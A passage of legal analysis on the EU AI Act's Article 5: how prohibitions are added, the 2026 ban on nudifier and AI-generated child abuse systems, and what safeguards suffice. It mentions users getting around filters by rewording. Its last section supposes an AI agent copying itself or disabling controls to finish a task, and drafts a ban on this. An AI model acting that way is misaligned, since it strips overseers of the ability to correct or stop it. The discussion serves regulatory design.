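For most EU laws, only the Commission can make a formal proposal. The treaties contain exceptions, some of which let Parliament or a group of member states start the process, but none covers internal-market law, the field to which the AI Act mainly belongs. Others can ask the Commission to act, and the table shows the three formal ways to do so. The first two are in the TFEU, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, and the third is in the EU's other main treaty, the Treaty on European Union (TEU).

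| Who asks | What a request requires | What the Commission owes in return |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament (Article 225 TFEU) | A majority of all its members | A proposal, or reasons for not making one |
| Council (Article 241 TFEU) | A simple majority of member states | A proposal, or reasons for not making one |
| Citizens (Article 11(4) TEU) | One million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least a quarter of member states | A reply within six months that explains what it will do and why |

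None of these requests obliges the Commission to propose anything. In October 2020, Parliament used Article 225 to ask for a law on the ethics of AI, and attached a complete draft. The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, but it had announced plans to regulate AI before the request, so the request may have affected the law's content more than the decision to propose one.

Citizens' initiatives are harder to organise. In 2021 the Reclaim Your Face campaign began collecting signatures for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, which several entries in Article 5 also concern, but it fell far short of the million it needed. Parliament still adopted some of the same demands as amendments to the Act, which suggests that campaigners may gain more by persuading legislators while a proposal is open than by trying to start a new one.

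The European Artificial Intelligence Board may issue opinions on any possible revision of Article 5, and it is the only body advising the Commission to which the Act expressly gives that task. The advisory forum, made up of companies, civil society and academics, gives opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them. The scientific panel of independent experts mainly helps the AI Office supervise general-purpose models. It can alert the Office to a dangerous model, but its alerts can lead only to measures under the existing rules.

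National market surveillance authorities must report to the Commission each year on the prohibited practices they have found and the action they took. These reports could become the best evidence of where Article 5 falls short. They will be less informative about practices that Article 5 does not cover, because it gives the authorities no reason to investigate them.

None of this advice binds the Commission, but political pressure can influence it. The Commission needs Parliament and the Council to pass the rest of its programme, and Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, although it has never done so.

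### From proposal to law

Article 294 TFEU sets out the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard way of making law. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Parliament sometimes needs only a majority of the votes cast and sometimes a majority of all its members (361 of 720), in which case an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

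A proposal for a new prohibition would go through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** The Commission sends its text to Parliament, the Council and the national parliaments. For internal-market laws, lawmakers must also consult the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups. Its opinion is not binding.
2. **First reading.** Parliament adopts a position by a majority of votes cast. If the Council approves that position, the proposal becomes law in Parliament's wording. Otherwise the Council adopts its own position and sends it to Parliament. Neither institution has a deadline.
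3. **Second reading.** Parliament has three months to respond. If it approves the Council's position or takes no decision, the Council's text becomes law. With 361 votes, Parliament can reject that text, which ends the procedure, or propose amendments. The Council then has three months to approve all of the amendments.
4. **Conciliation.** If the Council does not approve them all, the two institutions must convene a joint committee within six weeks. It has equal numbers from each side and six weeks to agree on a single text. If it fails, the proposal lapses.
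5. **Third reading.** Parliament, by a majority of votes cast, and the Council, by qualified majority, have six weeks to approve the joint text. They cannot change it.

Parliament or the Council can extend each three-month period by up to a month and each six-week period by up to two weeks. From the start of the second reading, the deadlines add up to about ten months, or more than thirteen with every extension. After adoption, the presidents of the two institutions sign the law and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. A new prohibition can start to apply after the law enters into force, which gives companies time to adapt.

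Few proposals need all these steps, because negotiators usually reach a deal in trilogues, which are private meetings between representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Article 294 does not mention trilogues. Each side first settles its negotiating position, and the negotiators then agree on a provisional text. Parliament adopts this text as its first-reading position and the Council approves the same wording, which ends the procedure.

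Lawmakers passed both the original AI Act and the Digital Omnibus in this way. In March 2026 the European Parliament (2026) voted on its amendments to the Omnibus and sent the matter back to its committees for negotiation. Once there is a deal, individual members have little chance of changing it. Two political groups tabled fourteen further amendments before Parliament's final vote that June, but according to a note from the Council of the EU, the plenary adopted only the negotiated compromise.

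The timetable can vary widely. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, and the Omnibus took less than eight months. The Omnibus had an unusual deadline because its sponsors wanted to postpone rules that would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. A separate proposal for a new prohibition would not necessarily have such a deadline.

### What national parliaments can do

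National parliaments can object to a proposal on grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough by themselves. They have eight weeks from receiving the proposal to send a reasoned opinion. Each country has two votes, split between the chambers if its parliament has two, for a total of 54.

If the opinions represent at least a third of the votes, the Commission must review its proposal, but it can keep the text if it gives reasons. If they represent a majority and the Commission still keeps the text, Parliament and the Council must consider the objection before the end of the first reading. Either can then stop the proposal, Parliament by a majority of votes cast and the Council by 55% of its members. The one-third threshold drops to a quarter for some proposals on police and criminal justice, but this lower threshold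 would not normally apply to an internal-market law.

Subsidiarity is unlikely to stop a ban on selling a type of AI system, because companies offer these systems across the EU and separate national bans would divide the market that the Act is meant to unify. National parliaments would have a better argument against a prohibition concerning policing or national security, where member states guard their powers more closely.

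### Adding a prohibition to an open proposal

When a proposal to amend the AI Act is before Parliament and the Council, either can add a prohibition to its own version of the text, even if the Commission did not propose one. The 2026 prohibition entered Article 5 this way. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that two of its committees proposed a ban on "nudifier" systems in their amendments to the Omnibus, a proposal meant to simplify the Act. The committees adopted their position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

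This route spares supporters of a new prohibition the hardest step, which is persuading the Commission to start the process. A government that mainly wants a delay or an exemption from the same proposal may also accept the prohibition in exchange. The disadvantage is that the prohibition can fail because of an unrelated disagreement. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) was preparing a five-part compromise on a separate dispute over how the Act should apply to products such as medical devices and machinery. If the talks had failed over that dispute, the prohibition would have failed too.

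This route also requires less preparation. The Commission normally studies the likely effects of a major proposal before publishing it, but nobody has to do so for a prohibition added as an amendment to a proposal. National parliaments see the positions that Parliament and the Council adopt, but they do not get another eight weeks to object. This may matter little for a narrow ban on a familiar abuse, but it would matter more for a ban with uncertain effects on research, open-source software or trade.

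An amendment must have some connection with the proposal. Parliament's rules exclude amendments that do not relate directly to the text they would change, although its president decides what qualifies. Drafters can supply the connection in the preamble, as they did in the Omnibus. The preamble describes the law's purpose as addressing "implementation challenges". A few paragraphs later, it justifies the new prohibition by citing the protection of women and children, and adds that the prohibition will clarify the duties of providers and deployers and so help with those challenges. No institution blocked the prohibition, even though this link is thin.

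Parliament and the Council cannot add another prohibition until the Commission proposes changes to the Act, because they have no proposal to amend. The wider evaluations due in 2028 and 2029 could lead to a proposal, or the Commission could make one sooner.

### How the Commission can resist

The Commission can oppose an added prohibition at two stages. Under Article 293 TFEU, the Council can change a Commission proposal only by unanimity. In most negotiations, the Commission accepts the compromise and alters its proposal to match, so a qualified majority is enough. If the Commission refuses, any one of the 27 governments can keep the prohibition out of the Council's first-reading position. At the second reading, the Council must also be unanimous to approve an amendment on which the Commission has given a negative opinion.

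This protection ends at conciliation, where a qualified majority in the Council is enough even if the Commission objects. Suppose Parliament included a prohibition in its first-reading position and the Council left it out. Parliament could restore it at second reading with 361 votes. If the Commission objected and the Council was not unanimous, the dispute would go to conciliation, where Parliament and a qualified majority of governments could adopt the prohibition. They would need to stay united for many months, and the whole proposal would lapse if conciliation failed.

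The Commission can also withdraw the proposal. The Court of Justice set the limits of this power in 2015, in Case C-409/13. The Commission had proposed a general law under which it could approve loans to neighbouring countries in financial difficulty. Parliament and the Council preferred to keep deciding on each loan through the ordinary legislative procedure. When they were about to agree on this change, the Commission withdrew its proposal, and the Council sued.

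The Court upheld the withdrawal but held that the Commission has no general veto. The Commission can withdraw a proposal only until the Council has acted, which in practice means until the Council adopts its first-reading position. It must explain its reasons to Parliament and the Council, and support them with evidence if either challenges the withdrawal in court. It may withdraw a proposal if the planned amendments would distort it so much that it could no longer achieve its aims, but not merely because it disagrees with them.

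A narrow prohibition in a broad amending law would rarely meet that test, because the remaining provisions would work as before. By withdrawing the proposal, the Commission would also lose everything else in it. In 2026 it would have lost the postponement of the high-risk rules only weeks before they were due to apply. The Commission would have a stronger case if Parliament and the Council attached a sweeping ban on frontier models to a proposal for reducing companies' compliance costs, because it could argue that they had turned the proposal into a different law.

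## The first addition to the list: the 2026 ban on sexual deepfake and child abuse systems

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act, made the first addition to Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, the article has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual material depicting identifiable people without their consent. The prohibition does not apply to providers of general image generators and chatbots if they have adequate safeguards.

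### How a ban entered a simplification law

The Commission published its proposal for the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, reduce companies' paperwork and give the AI Office more of the supervision, but it proposed no new prohibition. When national governments took up the idea of adding one in February 2026, they had to write their own wording. Belgium called it "the Spanish proposal" in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' written views.

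"Nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, had caused scandals for years before the Omnibus. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that users need only an email address to register and a portrait of the victim, and that the first few images are free. Respondents to a Commission consultation had raised the issue of degrading deepfakes by July 2025, four months before the Commission published a proposal without a ban.

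Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, drew political attention to sexual deepfakes. It gained a picture-editing feature in late December 2025, and users created and shared large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Digital Watch's *Europe aims to tighten AI rules and personal data standards* puts the number of non-consensual intimate images in the millions. Regulators opened investigations into X almost immediately under EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

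Those investigations also exposed the limits of existing law. Seck and Maier, who work at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, point out that the DSA applies to platforms and search engines. It can cover Grok inside X, but not a nudifier app that runs on its own website. The AI Act required deepfakes to carry a label, which does not prevent them. The code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models mentioned such images as a possible risk, but left each provider to decide whether to assess it. Michael McNamara, an MEP who co-led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now".

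By 11 February, six or seven weeks after Grok's new feature appeared, France and Spain had each proposed an addition to Article 5. Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* describes their texts as broadly similar. Köver instead traces the ban to an initiative by members of Parliament. Either way, the timing suggests that Grok made a ban urgent, and that the smaller scandals had already provided reasons for one. The recitals that justify the new prohibition refer to "nudification" applications in general and do not name Grok.

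Governments disagreed about using the Omnibus for this purpose. In comments compiled by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a new prohibition but wanted it drafted carefully to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia supported Spain's aim but warned against duplicating existing laws. Belgium also agreed with the aim, provided that it did not delay the rest of the law, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess the idea. Finland opposed anything that could complicate the talks, including new prohibited practices, because it thought companies needed to know well before August 2026 which high-risk rules would apply to them.

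The Council nevertheless included a prohibition in its negotiating mandate of 13 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted general approach on proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Parliament's position, adopted on 26 March, also contained a ban (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Since both sides accepted the principle, the negotiators argued about wording, and they reached a deal six weeks later.

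| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, without a new prohibition |
| 11 February 2026 | A Council document records the French and Spanish proposals |
| 13 March | The Council adopts its mandate |
| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position |
| 7 May | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal |
| June | Parliament approves the deal |
| 29 June | The Council adopts the law |
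| 24 July | The EU publishes the law in its Official Journal |
| 27 July | The law enters into force |
| 2 December | The new prohibition starts to apply |

The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to publication. The ban itself took about five and a half months from the French and Spanish texts. In the final vote, Parliament approved the Omnibus, which mostly concerned other matters, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

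Several institutions claimed credit for the ban. The Spanish government's announcement, *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026), presented the May deal as Spain's success. Ireland's minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, called her country "a strong and determined advocate" for the ban, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). McNamara said in a statement published by the European Parliament that he was proud Parliament had fought for it. The Commission's main contribution was its letter confirming the gap in the existing list.

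### Objections to the process

Some organisations that wanted protection against sexual deepfakes objected to the way lawmakers introduced it. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other groups, argues that lawmakers rushed the new prohibitions and used the wrong process, because Article 112 already provided for a review of the list. AlgorithmWatch's summary of the same analysis, also titled *The AI Omnibus*, accepts that the harms are "real and severe" but objects that lawmakers put the bans into a file they presented as technical simplification, while postponing safeguards elsewhere in the Act and leaving emotion recognition against migrants legal.

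Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* explains that the organisation had joined the Internet Watch Foundation and others in calling for a global ban on nudifying apps, and that the Omnibus, while still an open proposal, gave child protection groups a chance to pursue a ban in EU law.

Waiting for the review would not have produced a ban in 2026, because the Commission's report arrived thirteen days after the deal and proposed no legislation. The critics' argument about preparation is stronger, because several questions about safeguards and open-source software were still unanswered when the ban took effect.

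### What points (ba) and (bb) cover

Lawmakers inserted the two new entries after point (b). Point (ba) concerns both adults and children. It covers AI systems that create, without an identifiable person's consent, realistic images, recordings or similar material showing that person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It also covers systems that manipulate existing material to the same effect. Consent must be explicit, informed, freely given and specific to that generation or manipulation, so agreeing to be photographed does not count as consent to an app altering the photograph to show the person naked.

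Recital 12 of the amending law explains the limits of these terms. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. "Realistic" describes the person, not the scene, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count, but a cartoon or a body with physically impossible features would not. The ban also excludes nudes that depict no identifiable person and images of partly undressed people in which no intimate part is visible. Medical uses such as mammograms and anatomical simulations are lawful with the patient's consent or, exceptionally, without it when the patient cannot give it.

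Paragraph 1b adds an exception for editing. Changing the background or brightness of an existing nude photograph does not count as manipulation, because it neither exposes more of the body nor alters a sexual act. An edit that does either falls within point (ba), even if the original image was already explicit.

Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in the EU's 2011 directive. Consent is irrelevant, and the editing exception in paragraph 1b does not apply. The material need not show a real child, since recital 11 includes wholly synthetic images. The only exception is for people who have a legal justification for handling such material, under a "without right" defence in national law. Recital 13 gives as examples authorities investigating crimes and specialists who deliberately try to make a system produce the material to check whether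 it complies with the ban. How far such testers are protected could vary between countries.

Point (ba) has no equivalent exception for testing, so a company that wants to check whether its filters block non-consensual nudes would be safest using photographs of adults who have agreed to the test.

### Different conditions for providers and deployers

Read alone, the two points would prohibit almost any image generator that could produce such material, but paragraph 1a narrows them. Under that paragraph, a provider may not place a system on the market or put it into service if its intended purpose is to generate or manipulate the prohibited material, even if the system has safeguards.

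A provider also breaks the law, whatever the system's intended purpose, if all of the following are true:

- the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the prohibited material a reasonably foreseeable outcome;
- the outcome is reproducible, which suggests that a single freak result would not be enough;
- users can obtain it without significant technical modification;
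- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The word "capabilities" therefore appears in Article 5, but only as one reason why an outcome may be foreseeable. Announcements of the ban often made it sound broader. La Moncloa described it as covering systems "capable of generating or manipulating" the material, whereas under the adopted text a capable system with adequate safeguards remains legal. McNamara's phrase "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" is accurate for apps built for that purpose, but not for general tools.

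Deployers break the law only if they use a system in order to generate or manipulate the prohibited material, including by getting around the safeguards of a lawful system. According to recital 12, a deployer does not break the law by using a badly protected system for a lawful purpose, or if the system produces a nude by accident. For example, an advertising agency can keep using a generator for product photographs even if the provider should have protected it better.

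Many people who make sexual deepfakes do not count as deployers, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. Article 5 would not apply to a pupil who uses an app at home to make a fake nude of a classmate, but it would apply to the app's provider. The pupil may still be committing a crime. Seck and Maier note that from 2027 an EU directive on violence against women will make it a crime across the Union to produce such material and then make it accessible to the public. The directive will not cover someone who makes an image and keeps it, though national law or the law on child abuse material might.

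A business that breaks Article 5 can be penalised under the Act and also prosecuted for the same conduct. According to Recital 15, member states must respect the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence where both penalties are criminal in nature.

### Which safeguards are enough

Recital 12 gives examples of measures a provider could take. The provider could remove certain images from the training data, train the system to refuse requests, block suspicious instructions, or scan results before showing them to the user. It could also restrict who uses the system, detect abuse, and give victims a way to report it. A provider does not have to adopt all of these measures.

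Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material in each specific case. Providers must account for the tricks that users can be expected to try. Measures must also be reasonable for the specific system. An authority could therefore expect more of a company that runs its generator on its own website, where it can watch for abuse, than of one that distributes software for others to run.

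This standard will become stricter as safeguards improve, without lawmakers having to amend Article 5. A filter that was among the best available in 2026 may no longer suffice two years later. The drawback is that providers have to judge for themselves what the state of the art requires, and they can't be certain they are right.

Paragraph 1a requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, but the recital accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its provisions. A court would probably still avoid reading "reliably" as "always". Seck and Maier report that no technical safeguard can fully prevent such images, so requiring perfect prevention would prohibit nearly every capable image generator.

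The recital also leaves providers free to develop their systems' technical ability to create or edit images, video and audio. A company may train a system that can depict the human body in detail, for instance for medical teaching. Its duties under the ban begin when it places the system on the market or puts it into service.

### Three systems under the new rules

A typical nudifier app is the easiest case. A system's intended purpose depends partly on its advertising and instructions, and a website that invites users to undress anyone in a photograph describes a prohibited purpose. An operator might try to avoid the ban by posting a notice that users must have consent. But under Recital 12, services built for intimate images should be distributed in a way that lets the provider reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A tick-box for users would hardly meet that standard,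 because the user is not the person whose consent matters. If an authority still accepted that the app had a lawful purpose, the missing safeguards would probably make it illegal under the other condition.

A general image generator with filters is lawful if the filters are good enough. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude or sexual images of a person, but that users can get around these blocks. One successful workaround does not prove a breach. But if a simple rewording works repeatedly, the outcome is reproducible, and rewording a request is not a technical modification. The provider would then have to show that its safeguards as a whole still reduce the likelihood enough, and fix the weakness once it became known. A provider that ignored reports of a workaround would be in a much worse position than one that fixed it quickly.

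Grok is a general chatbot whose intended purpose is not to generate sexual images, so an authority would also examine its safeguards. Köver adds that when a general tool breaks the rules, the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the prohibited content. X could therefore comply by fixing or removing the image feature while keeping the rest of the chatbot.

The hardest case is an image generator that its developer releases for anyone to download and run, with a filter that users can remove by deleting a line of code. If the release includes the software needed to run the model, it counts as an AI system. The prohibited outcome is foreseeable, but it is unclear whether removing the filter is a "significant technical modification", which the law does not define. Deleting one line hardly seems significant. If it is not, the developer would need protection that is harder to remove,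 such as leaving explicit images out of the training data.

If users could restore the ability only by extensively retraining the model, the developer would probably have complied. Light retraining on a small set of images, which some hobbyists can do on a home computer, falls between these extremes. It changes the model itself, which is a reason to consider it a significant modification, but it may take little skill or money, so an authority could reasonably decide either way.

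Anyone who removes the protection and then markets the system is liable for it because, as Köver explains, the modified system counts as a new development. Paragraph 1a has no express rule on this, but the Act's general definition of a provider supports this reading. A person who modifies the system purely for private use is again outside Article 5.

The duty to correct misuse also works differently for open releases, because a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Recital 12 allows for this by making the assessment of corrective measures depend on how the provider distributes the system, and it explicitly mentions open-source releases. A reasonable correction might be to publish a safer version and remove the old one from official download pages.

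During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch pressed for this kind of limit. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, welcomed the ban but wanted it to apply only to systems without reasonable safeguards. According to Köver, the group was concerned that making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse would harm free research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it. By contrast, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, asked for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. The adopted text gives each side part of what it wanted, and how much it protects victims will depend largely on how authorities interpret "significant".

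### What critics find missing

Seck and Maier wrote in March, when Parliament and the Council had separate drafts of the ban and no agreed text. They criticised both drafts for not explaining which safeguards would be effective enough, and asked for providers to publish details that independent experts could test. The list and standard in recital 12 partly address this criticism. The new provisions do not require providers to explain their safeguards publicly, so outside experts will often have to test a system without knowing how its protections work.

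They also warned that checking consent could endanger privacy, especially for sex workers, because a provider may need to identify the person in an image and keep proof of their consent. The recital requires such checks to comply with data protection law but does not describe a safe method. A service could avoid the problem by refusing all realistic nudes of identifiable people, but this would also block material that the law allows.

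The most striking objection to the ban is that it would not cover all of the Grok images that prompted it. Many showed women in bikinis, and so did not necessarily reveal intimate parts or sexual acts. Lawmakers kept the ban limited to images that do, as recital 12 confirms. In recital 14, the European Union defends the prohibition as "closely tailored", which helps it withstand a challenge based on freedom of expression. A wider ban would have been harder to write without also covering ordinary swimwear advertising or virtual fitting rooms.

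Other gaps concern the businesses around the apps. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked images and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with such material. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. For another 22, they found "gateway" pages that showed the politician's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudifier app.

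Shultz and colleagues wanted the ban to cover gateway pages explicitly, because a page that only links to an app does not clearly place an AI system on the market or use one. They also proposed duties for app stores, payment companies and web hosts. The adopted prohibition has no such duties and sets no deadline for removing images, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours. Other EU laws would have to address these matters, since Article 5 concerns AI systems and those who provide or deploy them.

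### The first days of enforcement

National market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the AI Office. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for systems embedded in very large online platforms. It would therefore normally supervise Grok on X. A national authority would usually supervise a small nudifier service based on someone else's model.

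Member states were slow to prepare for enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* found that only eight had designated a market surveillance authority at the time. Even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws, and only a few countries, including Italy and Denmark, had done so. In Luxembourg, regulators could act against nudifiers under data protection law but not yet under the AI Act. Some countries have since caught up, including Germany, which gave the task to its Federal Network Agency in the summer. Köver reports that the agency received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI.

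The European Commission announced its first steps on the day the ban took effect. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, it requested information from Meta, Google Search and the app stores of Apple and Google, asking whether nudifier apps were available through their services and what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. These requests rely on the DSA rather than Article 5, and the announcement included no action against a provider under the new prohibition. Starting with these companies is sensible because app stores are often the main way people find the apps, and a few large companies are easier to reach than many small operators.

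The Commission opened a complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises and published draft guidelines on the ban. Anyone may comment on the draft until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply for at least the first five weeks of the ban without final guidance on which safeguards are adequate.

The ban's early results were poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, according to research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of Parliament. The tenth, which appeared to be offline, was governed by Estonian law. The sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed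 limit without speed cameras". Schilling has herself been targeted by deepfakes.

One afternoon is too short to judge the ban, since authorities need time to investigate and hear the companies concerned. But the operators had known the rules since July, and most evidently did not expect quick consequences. Fines may not deter the smaller ones. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the Act's two maximums, so an operator with a turnover of EUR 1 million would pay at most EUR 70,000. Losing access to app stores, search results and European customers would probably be a greater threat to such a company.

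## Banning a use and banning a capability

The prohibitions added in 2026 did not ban any capability in itself, since an image generator with good safeguards remains lawful. Whether lawmakers could ban a capability itself depends partly on which fact would trigger the ban and whether anyone could prove it.

### Seven possible triggers

Lawmakers can attach a prohibition to at least seven kinds of fact:

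- intended purpose: what the provider designs and advertises a system for;
- actual use: what a deployer does with it;
- effect on people, such as a distorted decision or unjustified treatment;
- way of building: the method someone uses to make a product, whatever the product does later;
- foreseeable output without safeguards: harmful results that users can readily obtain because the provider has not protected the system well enough;
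- capability: what a system or model is able to do, whether or not anyone asks for it;
- scale of training: usually the number of calculations that went into a model.

Suppose a chatbot could explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A ban on an intended purpose would apply only if the provider offered the chatbot for that task, and a ban on actual use would apply only once someone asked for the instructions. A ban on an effect would require actual or likely harm. A ban on a way of building AI systems might forbid training on certain virology data. Under a ban on foreseeable output without safeguards, the chatbot's legality would depend on how easily users could get past its filters. A ban on the capability would apply however good the filters were. A ban on training above a certain scale could apply even to a chatbot with no information about viruses.

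A use ban is a prohibition triggered by intended purpose or actual use. A capability ban applies to what a model or system can do, whatever its purpose. A safeguard-dependent ban applies when a system can foreseeably produce a harm and lacks adequate safeguards against it.

Article 5 uses every trigger on the list except capability and scale of training.

| Point | Subject | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
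| (a) | Manipulative techniques | Effect on people, or the aim of producing it |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerabilities | Effect on people, or the aim of producing it |
| (ba) | Non-consensual sexual deepfakes | Intended purpose, foreseeable output without safeguards, or actual use |
| (bb) | Child sexual abuse material | Same as (ba) |
| (c) | Social scoring | Actual use of the score and its effect on people |
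| (d) | Predicting crime from profiles | Intended purpose or actual use |
| (e) | Scraping faces | Way of building a database |
| (f) | Emotion recognition at work and in education | Intended purpose or actual use |
| (g) | Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Intended purpose or actual use |
| (h) | Live biometric identification by police | Actual use |

The original list therefore covered more than uses. A provider can break point (a) without meaning to manipulate anyone, if its system distorts people's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Point (e) applies while someone is still building a facial recognition database, even if nobody ever searches it. But point (e) covers AI systems that do the scraping to build a database, not how companies train AI.

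Most of the prohibitions on the list are still defined by an AI system's purpose, partly because the Act originally covered only systems with a specific intended purpose, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains.

None of the ten points makes an ability illegal by itself. A general chatbot may be able to guess a speaker's mood from a recording, and its provider is allowed to sell it, but an employer who uses it to monitor staff moods breaks point (f). An AI agent that can browse the web could probably collect faces, but point (e) does not prohibit every such agent.

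Points (ba) and (bb) come closest to a capability ban. For a general image generator, an authority must first establish that the system can produce the material foreseeably and repeatedly, which is a question about capability, and then that the safeguards are inadequate. Without the second condition, the prohibitions would work much like a capability ban. Lawmakers kept that condition deliberately, and in the preamble the European Union defends the prohibitions as "limited to requiring providers to implement" reasonable and adequate measures where a system has another purpose, which makes the ban a duty to install safeguards for those systems.

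### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Lawmakers could adapt this wording to some of the dangers that people associate with frontier models. A clause on biological weapons might prohibit:

> placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that provides material assistance in making or spreading a biological weapon, except where the person receiving that assistance is legally entitled to it.

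This wording is only an illustration. The conditions in paragraph 1a could follow it almost unchanged. A provider would break the law by offering a system for that purpose. It would also break the law by releasing a system whose inadequate safeguards foreseeably allowed users to obtain such assistance repeatedly, without significant technical modification. A deployer would break the law by using a system to make a weapon, which is already a serious crime.

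Most of the safeguards the European Union lists for image generators would also apply to models that could give instructions for a weapon. A provider could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter questions and answers, or limit some functions to verified scientists. Reporting by victims would help less, since people are unlikely to discover that a stranger has received such instructions.

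The exception would need careful drafting because vaccine developers and biosecurity laboratories ask many of the same questions an attacker would. Point (bb) is a better model than point (ba), since it exempts people with a legal justification, including those who test whether a system complies. "Material assistance" would also need a definition that excludes textbook explanations, such as how viruses spread. These help an attacker a little, but prohibiting them would also ban AI biology tutors.

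Two parts of the 2026 standard look too lenient for weapons. It accepts safeguards that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of prohibited output, and it covers only reproducible output. A filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts might be adequate for sexual deepfakes, where each failure can badly hurt one person. The same failure rate would be much harder to accept if one complete answer could help someone start an epidemic. Lawmakers could require safeguards in proportion to the worst foreseeable result and drop the reproducibility condition.

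A clause on cyberattacks might prohibit:

> placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that gains access to information systems without the authorisation of their owners, or that produces software for doing so.

Authorisation would separate permitted from prohibited uses, as consent does in point (ba). Security firms attack their clients' networks with permission to find weaknesses, using much the same code as criminals. A provider usually cannot tell from a request whether it comes from a security firm or a criminal, but it could verify customers before giving them the most powerful functions. The clause would go further than the ban one member state suggested in 2025 on systems meant for malware, because it would also cover general-purpose systems with weak safeguards.

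Under either clause, a model with a dangerous ability would stay legal if its provider had strong safeguards. That suits a technology with many good uses, but a thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without the provider's filters, and a later change to the filters could expose the ability.

A ban that depends on safeguards can come close to a capability ban when no safeguard works. The 2026 standard requires safeguards to be effective as well as state of the art. If even the best available measures were not effective enough, a provider would have to remove the capability or keep the system off the market until someone found a better method. This could matter most for models that anyone can download, since users can remove many of the protections. A provider might object that the measures need only be "reasonable", and a court would have to decide whether that is a valid defence.

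### Dangers without a user's request

The 2026 wording assumes that a person asks a system for something harmful, and that the provider can block the request or the result. Self-replication and escape from human control may involve no such person. A clause might cover:

> an AI system that copies itself to other computers, or prevents people from correcting it or shutting it down, without the authorisation of those responsible for it.

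This outcome can occur without any user wanting it. An agent with a long task might copy itself because a copy would help it finish, or disable a control that was slowing it down. Refusal training and filters on users' instructions might not help, since the instructions could be harmless. Relevant safeguards would include restricting the agent's internet access, monitoring its actions and keeping a reliable way to stop it.

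Other parts of the 2026 wording would also fit badly. Safeguards must take account of foreseeable "misuse", but nobody would be misusing a system that escaped on its own. Deployers break the law only if they use a system for the prohibited purpose, and few would intend to lose control of one. The duty to correct observed problems might take effect too late, because a system that had copied itself widely could be hard to remove. An authority would also struggle to show that an escape was reproducible if it happened only once, under conditions that investigators could not recreate.

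In automated AI research, by contrast, the user is often the developer, who wants the output. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this use of AI as "especially consequential". Each step, such as writing code that speeds up an experiment, may be harmless in itself. The concern is that together these steps let AI systems help build more capable successors faster than people can check them. A filter that blocked every contribution to AI research would also block much ordinary programming.

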